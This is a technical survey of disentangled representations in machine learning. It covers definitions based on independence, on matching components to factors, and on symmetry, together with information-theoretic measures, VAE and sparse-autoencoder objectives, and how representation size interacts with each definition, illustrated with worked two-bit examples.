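# Disentangled representations: definitions, metrics and the effect of representation size

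## What disentanglement asks of a learned representation

A learned representation is the list of m numbers, called components, that a trained model computes from an input, such as an image or a piece of text. Researchers call a representation disentangled when separate components, or separate groups of them, represent separate underlying properties of the data. For example, one component might represent an object's position and another its size. These properties are called factors, and d is the number of factors. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) found little agreement on what counts as a factor, or on whether a factor should occupy one component or several.

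*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a standard test dataset, illustrates these terms. Each image is 64 pixels on a side and shows one white shape on black. A program generated the images by varying five factors: shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), orientation (40 values), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white, so d = 5. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images and makes the factors independent across the dataset. For example, knowing that an image contains a heart doesn't help predict the heart's position.

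The raw pixels can already be treated as a representation with 4,096 components, but it is badly entangled. Moving the heart slightly to the right switches some pixels on and others off, and turning it changes many of the same pixels, so no single pixel represents position or angle. A disentangled representation of the same image could have five components, each of which changes with its own factor and not with the other four.

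### Where the goal came from

The goal of disentanglement is older than the term. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) considered three answers to the question of what the relay stations between sense organ and brain are for. One was that they recode sensory messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here means the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message does not fill. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so a channel that transmits each point separately uses much of its capacity on what the receiver could have guessed.

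Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, turned this into a training procedure for neural networks. A factorial code has statistically independent components and allows the input to be reconstructed, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its components. Schmidhuber gave each component a small predictor network that learns to predict it from all the others. Training adjusts the predictors to reduce their errors and the components to increase them. For binary components, the goal is that no predictor can do better than always guessing the component's average value. Schmidhuber expected such codes to help split scenes into objects, speed up later learning and detect new associations, which would appear as dependence between formerly independent components.

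Redundancy reduction appealed to Barlow at first partly because it was economical, but he came to think he had overrated economy. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) notes that the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons. Information cannot increase along the way, so if capacity grows, redundancy must grow with it. This redundancy might be useful to a brain because an animal needs to estimate how often things happen, and a compact code, in which each neuron takes part in many messages, makes such counting unreliable. In a simple model, counting R different inputs reliably took about R components, while log₂ R binary components are enough to tell them apart. For dSprites, that means about 737,280 components for reliable counting and 20 for telling the inputs apart. Barlow still saw value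 in finding statistical structure and putting it in a form that is easy to recognise.

Machine learning researchers had a different concern, which was reusing representations across tasks. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) described an image as the product of interacting light sources, object shapes and surface materials, so that a shadow can create the illusion of an edge where the object has none. A system built for one task can learn to ignore the lighting, but designers rarely know in advance which factors later tasks will need. The paper therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. Invariance, by contrast, removes a factor's influence. As a working test, *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) added that a simple transformation of the representation, such as a linear one, should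 be enough to predict each factor, ideally using only a few components. In 2019, *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* found that many had argued that such representations help with later tasks, but that there was little evidence for this.

The newest motive for disentanglement comes from interpretability, the attempt to understand what trained networks compute. Inside a language model, each piece of text produces long vectors of numbers called activations, and single entries of these vectors often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a leading explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. The features then lie along overlapping directions, and researchers try to separate them. Unlike in dSprites, where the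 generating factors are known, researchers have to estimate both the factors and their number from the activations.

### Four measures of information

Four quantities from information theory measure how independent components are and how much two of them repeat each other. Here y is a factor, a and b are components or groups of components, and logarithms are base 2, so the unit is the bit.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it:

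$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the orientation factor in dSprites, with 40 equally common values, has about 5.3 bits.

Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(a;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid a),$$

where H(y | a) is the average entropy of y that remains once a is known. If a is a copy of a fair coin y, the mutual information is 1 bit; if a is a different coin, it is 0.

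Conditional mutual information measures what a adds about y for someone who already knows b:

$$I(a;y\mid b) = I(a,b;y) - I(b;y).$$

Knowing b can raise or lower the information a gives about y. If a and b are both copies of y, then a adds nothing once b is known, and the value drops from 1 bit to 0. The value rises in an example that *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) uses as a warning. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let y = a XOR b (exclusive or), which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Neither a nor b alone gives any information about y, but together they determine it, so I(a;y | b) is 1 bit.

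Total correlation extends the idea of dependence to a whole set of components at once. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$TC(z_1,\dots,z_m) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} H(z_j) - H(z_1,\dots,z_m).$$

Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero only when all the components are independent. *Total Correlation*, a manual page for the information-theory software library dit, gives 1 bit for two copies of a fair bit and 2 bits for three copies. Checking components pair by pair cannot replace it. For a, b and a XOR b, every pair is independent, yet any two determine the third, and the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010) uses this example to show why pairwise measures can miss structure. Schmidhuber encountered the same problem in training, where a linear predictor cannot detect an XOR relation among three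 components, so the network gets no signal to remove it.

Total correlation also connects the early work on coding with later models. If a code loses nothing, the data determine its joint entropy, so the only way to reduce total correlation is to reduce the sum of the separate entropies. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) tried to do this in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, and proved that in some cases a larger output channel allows a lower entropy, and therefore a less redundant code. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, trace the same principle to recent neural networks whose training objective penalises total correlation directly.

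### Models that learn representations

An autoencoder consists of two functions trained together. The encoder maps an input x to m components, and the decoder maps those components back to an approximation x̂ of the input. Over n samples, training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|x^{(i)}-\hat{x}^{(i)}\right\|^2 .$$

This is the term that Schmidhuber used to keep a code invertible. It rewards the preservation of information and nothing else. Suppose that one component holds horizontal position and another vertical position. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so that each component now mixes the two, and let the decoder undo the rotation: the error stays exactly the same. A plain autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its inputs perfectly and still be thoroughly entangled. (Boltzmann machines, an older family of probabilistic networks, also learn components from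 unlabelled data.)

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds noise and a charge for information. For each input the encoder produces a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ for every component, and the decoder receives the random value zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

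The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) departs from a fixed reference p(z) whose components are independent standard Gaussians. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, while β-VAE usually sets β above 1. A component that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information, so the model can leave spare components unused.

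Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on images of a blurred spot whose only factors were its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four components, while the β-VAE used two. They hypothesize that components line up with the factors, rather than with some rotation of them, because some factors improve the reconstruction more than others and are therefore worth encoding more precisely. The model sets the noise separately for each component, so the easiest way to vary the precision would be to give each factor its own component.

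Burgess and colleagues tested part of this by giving a simplified model the true dSprites factors and raising the amount of information it could transmit from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only position. It added scale at about 6 nats, then shape and orientation. So different factors become worth encoding at different information limits. But because the model received the factors already separated, the experiment cannot establish that a VAE would separate them unaided.

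A sparse autoencoder works the other way round from a compressing model: it has far more components than its input has dimensions, but uses few of them at a time. Its input is usually the activation vector x of another network, and each component has a direction wⱼ attached to it. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the reconstruction is

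$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,w_j ,$$

where b is a learned offset and fⱼ(x) is the strength of component j, a weighted sum of the input's entries plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,\|w_j\| .$$

The second term penalizes every component in use, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term includes the length of wⱼ because the model could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. Under its own penalty, a VAE can drop a component for the whole dataset, while a sparse autoencoder's objective favors keeping a component that is inactive on nearly every input, provided that it is useful on the rest.

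### Two bits under three codes

An example small enough to work out by hand helps in comparing definitions and scores. Suppose each input has two factors, colour and shape, which are independent fair bits. Code A has one component for each factor. Code B adds a second copy of colour to code A. Code C stores colour in its first component and colour XOR shape in its second.

| Colour | Shape | Code A | Code B | Code C |
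|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

None of the codes loses anything, because the four inputs always receive four different codewords. These are equally likely, so the joint entropy is 2 bits in each case. Every component equals 1 in exactly two of the four rows and has an entropy of 1 bit. The total correlations follow:

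- Code A: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.
- Code B: 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit.
- Code C: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

Code B has a total correlation of 1 bit because it duplicates colour. Code C has a total correlation of 0, although most people would call it entangled. Its second component flips when either the colour or the shape changes, and reading the shape requires both components. But the two components are independent and the input can be recovered from them, so code C meets Schmidhuber's conditions for a factorial code as well as code A does. Total correlation cannot distinguish code C from code A because its formula includes only the components, not the factors.

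### What "size" can mean

"Size" has at least three meanings in this literature, and one can change without the others changing. Code B could be called too large in one of these senses, because it has three components where two would do.

The simplest measure of a representation's size is the number of components allotted, m, which the designer chooses before training. Another is the number of active components, those whose values change with the input and so carry information. If code A is given a third component that is always 0, m rises to three, the same as in code B, but the number of active components stays at two. The total correlation also stays at 0, because a constant has no entropy. Schmidhuber expected surplus components to become constant in this way, since once a factorial code is complete, the remaining components can satisfy the independence condition by emitting constants.

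Many of the components allotted to a representation may never be active. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million components, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They called a component dead if it was never active over a sample of ten million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the components were dead, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million active ones. A 32-fold increase in allotted components therefore produced only about an 11-fold increase in active ones. Papers on sparse autoencoders also use "active" for the components that are nonzero on a particular token. In this sense, Templeton and colleagues report an average of fewer than 300 active components per token for each of the three dictionaries.

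The remaining meaning is the number of components used for each factor. Code B uses two for colour and one for shape. In the experiment with the blurred spot, the ordinary VAE used four components for two factors and the β-VAE used two. Using more than one component for a factor can be acceptable. Higgins and colleagues note that colour could take a single hue component or several components for red, green and blue. The counts don't always add up to m, because one component can serve several factors. In code C, reading the colour takes the first component and reading the shape takes both, so the counts add up to three although the code has only two components. Anyone can make this count for dSprites because the factors come with the images, but there is no such list of factors for a language model.

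## Definitions by independence and by matching components to factors

One common type of definition requires the components to be statistically independent of each other, and another requires them to correspond to the factors. In a dataset such as dSprites, the factors themselves are independent, so a representation with one component per factor satisfies both. The difference matters when a model finds independent components that are not the factors, or when the factors are correlated.

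### Independent components

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, say that disentanglement in the literature usually means independence between components. In a VAE, this requirement applies across the whole dataset. When inputs are picked at random and encoded with the usual noise, the resulting components must have a total correlation of zero. One practical advantage is that this can be checked without knowing the factors.

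Code C from the two-bit example, which stores colour and colour XOR shape, passes this check despite being entangled. Continuous components can also pass it while entangled. If two independent standard Gaussian variables are rotated by 45 degrees, the results are still independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes the original two. Mathieu and colleagues showed that the β-VAE objective with the standard Gaussian reference is also unchanged by rotation if the encoder can correlate the noise in different components. This is compatible with Burgess and colleagues' explanation of why components line up with factors, which relies on an encoder that sets the noise for each component separately.

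Code C's independence also depends on the data. If one shape becomes nine times as common as the other, the total correlation of code C rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, while that of code A stays at 0. A representation can therefore pass the test on one dataset and fail it on another, even if the encoder is the same.

Mathieu and colleagues objected instead that independence is too simple a structure for complex data. They proposed a generalisation called decomposition, which requires that the encodings of different inputs overlap to an appropriate degree and that the distribution of the components over the dataset match a structure the designer builds into the reference distribution p(z). Such structures include independence, sparsity, clusters and hierarchies. To encourage sparsity in two components, for example, the designer can choose a cross-shaped distribution, in which usually only one of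 the two is far from zero.

The overlap depends mainly on how noisy the encoder is. Too little noise can make the model behave like a lookup table, where similar inputs need not have similar codes, while too much leaves the code with little information about the input. They argue that β mostly controls this overlap. When the distributions are Gaussian, a β-VAE is equivalent, up to a rescaling, to an ordinary VAE with an extra reward for noisy encodings. This helps explain why raising β doesn't always improve disentanglement. In their experiments, simple changes that made p(z) no longer rotationally symmetric improved disentanglement with little or no loss in reconstruction.

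Decomposition leaves the choice of structure to the designer. Mathieu and colleagues accept that this makes it subjective, and add that choosing independence is subjective too. But the problem with code C remains, because the requirements of decomposition still don't involve the factors. If the designer chooses two independent fair bits as the desired structure, code C matches it as well as code A does.

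### Matching components to factors

A definition that mentions the factors can exclude code C, but it must state clearly how components and factors should match. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, distinguish two versions in the literature. In the first, a change in a single factor should change a single component, as *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) puts it. In the second, a change in a single component should correspond to a change in a single factor. Code B, which stores colour twice, fails the first because a change of colour changes two components. It satisfies the second, at least for each component taken separately, because no component responds to more than one factor.

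In 2018 two groups replaced such one-line definitions with lists of properties. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, report that they developed their criteria independently of Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The lists are nearly the same, but the names differ:

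- **Modularity:** each component carries information about at most one factor. Eastwood and Williams call this disentanglement.
- **Compactness:** one component, or at most a few, carries each factor. Eastwood and Williams call this completeness, and for them the ideal is exactly one.
- **Explicitness:** a simple predictor, such as a linear one, can read the factors from the representation. The counterpart in Eastwood and Williams is informativeness, which they measure by how accurately a trained predictor recovers the factors.

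Explicitness combines how much information a representation contains with how easy that information is to use. Ridgeway and Mozer illustrate this with two codes that each carry 1 bit about a binary factor, though a straight line can separate the factor's two values in only one of them. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, therefore treat information content and ease of use as separate properties. For example, a noisy copy of the factors is easy to read but has lost information, while raw images may contain all the information but require a powerful predictor to extract it.

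Here is how the three codes do if compactness means exactly one component per factor:

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| Compact | Yes | No, colour takes two components | No, shape needs both components |
| Explicit | Yes | Yes | For colour only |

Code C contains all the information about shape, but a linear rule can get the shape right for at most three of the four inputs. Whether the code is modular depends on what "information about a factor" means. Its second component gives zero bits about colour alone and zero bits about shape alone, so the code satisfies the literal wording of the definition. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, avoid this by defining modularity through dependence, so that each component must be computable from its own factor alone. Code C fails this test because computing its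 second component requires both colour and shape.

The properties can also conflict in trained models. Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs on images of video game characters and found that raising β improved modularity but made the factors harder to read from the representation. A single score that combined the two could hide this trade-off.

If a matching definition requires each component to carry at most one factor, m components can cover at most m factors. Mathieu and colleagues argue that real data usually has far more factors than the model has components, so a faithful one-to-one match is impossible. They also doubt that most real datasets have a well-defined set of true factors, or that a finite sample contains enough information to recover them. The argument about the number of factors is convincing for a VAE with ten components, but it is harder to apply to a sparse dictionary with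 millions, because nobody knows whether the data has more or fewer factors than that.

### Does each factor need its own single component?

Whether a representation with more components than factors can count as disentangled depends largely on whether the definition requires compactness. For Eastwood and Williams, the ideal representation with m = d copies the factors, except for their order and scale. If m is larger than d, they expect the same copy plus some "dead" components that carry no information. By this standard, the ideal three-component code for the two-bit example is code A plus a constant component, and code B is not ideal.

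Ridgeway and Mozer accept modularity and explicitness as defining properties but reject compactness. They argue that compactness can make a representation less useful. For example, orientations of 1° and 359° are almost the same, yet they are at opposite ends of a single scale from 0° to 360°. Two components that hold the sine and cosine of the angle keep them close together. They also argue that a network forced to find a minimal code has few solutions available and can get stuck in a poor one during training, while redundancy creates many equivalent solutions.

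Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, also consider modularity more important than compactness in practice. They point out that many useful factors are composites, such as a speaker's voice, which includes pitch, speech rate and other characteristics that even speech experts cannot fully list. Assessing compactness requires dividing such a factor into parts that each fit in one component. Modularity requires only that the voice stay within its own group of components.

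Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that a model may use several components to represent one angle. They rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five factors (two viewing angles and three colour values) and gave each model ten components. The most compact model was InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that a second network can recover some of the generator's inputs from its images. It still used three components for the horizontal viewing angle, and the other models used significantly more. Several components resembled sine or cosine functions of that angle.

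The arguments against compactness support different kinds of extra component. The sine of an angle usually leaves two possible angles, and the cosine determines which is right, so each adds information, whereas the second copy of colour in code B adds none. The training argument does support copies, but only as an aid to learning, not as part of the finished representation. Without compactness, the definition does not distinguish between these cases, and a code that repeated colour a thousand times would still be modular and explicit. Eastwood and colleagues suggest reporting size separately, partly because larger representations tend to be more informative and easier to read.

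Carbonneau and colleagues explain when the choice makes a difference. If m = d and the representation includes every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness, because there are no spare components. The reverse doesn't hold, because a single component with four values could store both colour and shape while a second component stayed constant. Each factor would then occupy only one component, but both would occupy the same one. Once m exceeds d, a representation can be modular without being compact. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having more components than measured factors, to leave room for composite and unmeasured factors.

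### When the factors are correlated

So far colour and shape have been independent, which is unusual in real data. Almudévar and Ortega use the example of fruit, where yellow things are shaped like bananas far more often than like strawberries. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of bananas and strawberries, where 95% of the bananas are yellow and the rest are red, while 95% of the strawberries are red and the rest are yellow. Colour and shape then share 0.71 bits of information.

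In this dataset, a component that records the shape perfectly also gives 0.71 bits about the colour. Although nothing is wrong with this component, it violates modularity as defined in 2018 because it carries information about two factors. A matching component for colour would share the same 0.71 bits with the shape component, so the two cannot be independent. The two families of definition, which agree on dSprites, therefore contradict each other here. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, combine both in a strict definition that requires independent components, each corresponding exactly to a factor. They note that this definition often applies only to toy datasets.

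Almudévar and Ortega solve the problem by asking what a component adds once its own factor is known. Let zⱼ be the component meant for factor yᵢ, and let y₋ᵢ and z₋ⱼ be all the other factors and components. The input is x, and u stands for nuisances, which are properties such as background or shadows that are irrelevant to the task. They define four properties:

- **Factors-invariance**, I(zⱼ; y₋ᵢ | yᵢ) = 0, is their replacement for modularity. For someone who already knows that the fruit is a banana, the shape component adds nothing about its colour. The shape component therefore passes, despite the 0.71 bits. Code C fails: if its second component is meant for shape, it gives a full bit about colour once the shape is known.
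- **Nuisances-invariance**, I(zⱼ; u | yᵢ) = 0, has no counterpart in the 2018 lists. It excludes a shape component that also changes with the shadows.
- **Representations-invariance**, I(yᵢ; z₋ⱼ | zⱼ) = 0, is their replacement for compactness. The other components may carry information about the factor, as long as they add nothing to what zⱼ already gives.
- **Explicitness**, I(yᵢ; x | z) = 0, means that the whole representation z keeps everything that the input reveals about the factor. Unlike Ridgeway and Mozer's version, it doesn't require the information to be easy to read, so code C has this property for both factors.

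Code B, which failed earlier, passes under representations-invariance because the second copy of colour adds nothing once the first is known. A sine and cosine pair fails if its components are considered one at a time, because the cosine adds information that the sine lacks. These results are almost the opposite of what the argument against compactness was meant to protect. The pair can pass only if it is treated as a single variable.

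Two conditions together imply all four properties. A component is minimal for its factor if I(zⱼ; x | yᵢ) = 0, so that it contains only information about that factor. It is sufficient if I(yᵢ; x | zⱼ) = 0, so that it contains everything the input reveals about the factor. Almudévar and Ortega prove that sufficiency is equivalent to representations-invariance and explicitness together. Minimality implies factors-invariance and nuisances-invariance, but is stricter than the two combined. Suppose a component stores the shape together with colour XOR shadow, where colour, shadow and shape are independent fair bits. Given the shape, the component reveals nothing about colour alone or shadow alone, but it still contains a bit unrelated to shape.

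The researchers tested scores based on these two properties on artificial representations of four factors, varying how strongly the factors depended on each other and how far each component mixed them. Only the new scores consistently met the researchers' criteria for a good score, including reaching the maximum for unmixed components at every level of dependence. The researchers then trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, including dSprites, and evaluated them with different correlations between the factors. The sufficiency score remained a good guide to how accurately a classifier trained on 1,000 examples could predict the factors, while the other scores became less reliable as the correlations grew.

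One of their criteria is debatable. They wanted a mixed representation to score higher as the factors became more dependent, because colour then gives more information about shape. In the extreme case, every banana in the dataset is yellow and every strawberry is red. A component that records only colour is then both minimal and sufficient for shape, but predicting shape from it would fail for a red banana. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, identify this as a general loophole in definitions based on mutual information, which assume a fixed distribution of factors even though the distribution can change between training and use.

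Recent proposals try to close the loophole by defining factors through their effects on the data instead of their frequencies. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, note that distinct factors can be correlated, as hair length and gender are, and require that small changes in two different factors move the input in perpendicular directions. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, offer several conditions of this kind. The simplest is that different factors affect different pixels, which suits separate objects in a scene better than the colour and shape of one banana.

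### Which definitions imply which

Zhang and Sugiyama compared the definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. For ordinary functions, the main results need little of the theory. They assume that every combination of factors is possible and that different combinations produce different inputs. The representation has one part for each factor, and a part may consist of several components. Three properties are then possible:

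- The encoder is modular: part i depends only on factor i.
- The encoder is explicit: some decoder can recover all the factors from the whole representation, however complicated that decoder is.
- The decoder is modular: it can recover factor i from part i alone. Zhang and Sugiyama relate this to compactness.

Their central result is that the first two properties imply the third. If factor i changes while the other factors stay fixed, only part i of the representation can change, because the encoder is modular, and the representation must change, because the encoder is explicit. So part i has a different value for each value of factor i, and the factor can be read from that part alone.

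The proof assumes that every combination of factors is possible. If all bananas are yellow and all strawberries are red, an encoder can keep the shape part constant and store the colour in the colour part. This encoder is modular, and the whole representation determines the shape, but the shape part alone doesn't. Factors can still be correlated, and the result holds even with only one red banana and one yellow strawberry, because these definitions ignore how often each combination occurs.

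Most of the other implications fail. The table below gives counterexamples from Zhang and Sugiyama, with codes B and C for comparison.

| Representation | Modular encoder | Explicit encoder | Modular decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | Yes | No | No |
| Two continuous factors rotated by 45 degrees | No | Yes | No |
| Every part holds a copy of all the factors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code B, with both copies of colour in one part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
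| Code C | No | Yes | No |

The constant representation shows that modularity is not enough by itself, and the rotation shows that explicitness is not enough either. The representation with a copy of everything in every part shows that a modular decoder doesn't guarantee a modular encoder. Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement, which agrees with Ridgeway and Mozer.

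They also separate two meanings of "not compact". The first is that a part contains information about another part's factor. This makes the representation entangled, which they want to avoid. The second is only that a part has several components, which they regard as mostly harmless and sometimes useful, for example when the factor is an angle. A larger representation can therefore be disentangled under this definition, as long as the additional components stay within the right parts.

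Redundant components have one drawback in Zhang and Sugiyama's analysis. Code B has three binary components and so eight possible codewords, but only four correspond to an input. The other four give the two copies of colour different values. Editing an image by changing a component and decoding the result could easily produce one of these meaningless codewords. For such uses, Zhang and Sugiyama also require every possible codeword to correspond to some combination of factors, as code A's do.

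## Definitions by symmetry and by recovery of the true factors

The definitions so far take the list of factors as given. Higgins and colleagues tried to do without one by starting from transformations of the world, such as moving an object or changing its colour, and specifying how a representation should respond to them. Researchers who study identifiability assume that true factors exist but are unknown, and ask when a trained model is certain to recover them. The two approaches can require different numbers of components for the same data.

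### Transformations in place of factors

An apple is still an apple after someone moves it from a table into a bag. Higgins and colleagues call such a change a symmetry transformation, because it alters one aspect of the world and leaves others as they were. Their example is a small grid with one object on it. The object can step left, right, up or down, and its hue can step around a colour circle. The edges of the grid wrap around, so an object that steps off the right edge reappears on the left. The definition has four steps:

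1. The transformations form a group. This means that doing one after another gives a transformation that is also in the set, that doing nothing counts as a transformation, and that each transformation has another that undoes it. Without the wrapped edges this would fail, because an object at the right edge could not step right.
2. The group splits into subgroups. Here they are the horizontal steps, the vertical steps and the hue steps. Every transformation combines exactly one element from each subgroup, and the order of the three makes no difference. The notation for this is G = G₁ × G₂ × G₃, a direct product.
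3. The representation changes in step with the world. Let h(w) be the representation of an image of the world in state w. Each transformation g must have a counterpart that acts on the representation, so that h(g·w) = g·h(w). Moving the object and then encoding the image gives the same result as encoding the image first and then applying the counterpart. A map with this property is equivariant.
4. The representation splits into subspaces, one for each subgroup. Each subspace changes only under its own subgroup.

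A representation is disentangled only with respect to a given split of the group, and a different split can change the result. In the two-bit example, the natural subgroups are "flip the colour" and "flip the shape". Code A passes, and so does code B, whose two copies of colour form one subspace. Code C, which stores colour and colour XOR shape, fails because flipping the colour changes both of its components. But the group can also be split into "flip both" and "flip the shape". Flipping both changes only the first component of code C, and flipping the shape changes only the second, so code C is disentangled under this split and code A is not.

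Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group can have splits that mix colour and position. They assume that the structure of the world makes one split natural, and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and observing what stays the same. Even a single ring of positions can have an unwanted split. If the positions are numbered 0 to 5, jumps of three change only whether the number is odd or even, while jumps of two change only its remainder after division by 3. A representation could store these two remainders in separate subspaces and pass. (Higgins and colleagues illustrate the point with a ring of four, but that group has no such split.)

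Rotations about three axes don't form a direct product, because turning an object by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. The definition therefore requires a single subspace for all rotations. Colour can still have its own subspace, since turning an object doesn't affect its colour.

This definition doesn't involve probabilities, so correlated factors cause less trouble than they do for definitions based on independence. Even if 95% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow, turning a yellow banana red still produces a possible image. Problems arise when a transformation leads to something that cannot occur. In dSprites, for example, the shapes have a leftmost and a rightmost position, so horizontal steps don't form a group. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries*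 (2026) objects more broadly that in many realistic settings, symmetries hold only partly, locally or in certain contexts, and no single group acts on every state. A wall in the middle of the grid, for instance, would prevent a single group from acting on every state.

### The linear version needs two components for a cycle

Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which every transformation multiplies the representation by a matrix. They expect this to help an agent learn to predict the effects of its actions. The stricter requirement also sets a minimum size for the representation.

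Suppose a single component holds the object's column on a grid with N columns. A linear transformation of one number can only multiply it by a constant, so each step to the right multiplies the component by some λ. After N steps the object is back where it started, so λᴺ must equal 1, and the only real solutions are 1 and −1. One component can therefore distinguish at most two columns.

With two components, a step can be a rotation. On a grid with four columns, the codes for the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each step to the right is a quarter turn. For column p and row q on a grid with N of each, the representation is

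$$h(p,q)=\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi p}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi p}{N},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi q}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi q}{N}\right).$$

A step to the right rotates the first pair by 2π/N and leaves the second pair alone:

$$\rho(\text{right})=\begin{pmatrix}R & 0\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{N} & -\sin\tfrac{2\pi}{N}\\[2pt] \sin\tfrac{2\pi}{N} & \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{N}\end{pmatrix}.$$

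Two cyclic factors therefore need four components, and hue adds two more, for a total of six. This conflicts with Eastwood and Williams's ideal of one component per factor but agrees with Ridgeway and Mozer's argument for storing an angle as a sine and a cosine.

The general version doesn't require the second component. A single component could hold the column number, and each step could add 1 and return to 0 after the last column. Higgins and colleagues trained a variant of the β-VAE on their grid world and got a similar representation, with one component for each factor. Each step changed the relevant component by a roughly constant amount, but the representation lost the wrap-around, so the first and last columns were far apart. A representation that keeps neighbouring positions on a continuous cycle close together needs at least two components, even if the transformations are not linear.

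The subspaces also don't have to line up with individual components. If one component encodes horizontal position and another encodes vertical position, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both components respond to both kinds of movement. The rotated representation still satisfies the symmetry definition, because its two subspaces are now the diagonals, but it fails modularity when each component has to match one factor. In this respect the symmetry definition is weaker than the matching definitions, although Higgins and colleagues present it as agreeing with them on modularity.

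In a thesis on the linear version, Tonnaer describes a looser alternative that Bouchacourt and colleagues proposed in 2021. It does not require separate subspaces and lets each subgroup act on the whole representation. This accommodates rotations about different axes and avoids sudden jumps in the encoder, but separate parts of the representation no longer have to stand for separate things.

### Measuring the linear version

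Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, devised a score that follows the linear definition directly. Suppose that known transformations gᵢ of one starting image produced all n images xᵢ. Encode each image and then undo its transformation in the representation. If the definition holds, every result lands on the code of the starting image. The score is the average squared distance of the results from their mean:

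$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\rho(g_i)^{-1}h(x_i)-M\right\|^2,\qquad M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(g_i)^{-1}h(x_i).$$

The best score is zero. The right matrices ρ are usually unknown, so the full score is the lowest value over all matrices that split in the required way. For cyclic factors, Tonnaer and colleagues compute an upper bound on this score. They isolate the variation due to one factor, keep the two directions in which the codes vary most, and test which whole-number multiple of the known angle brings the codes closest together.

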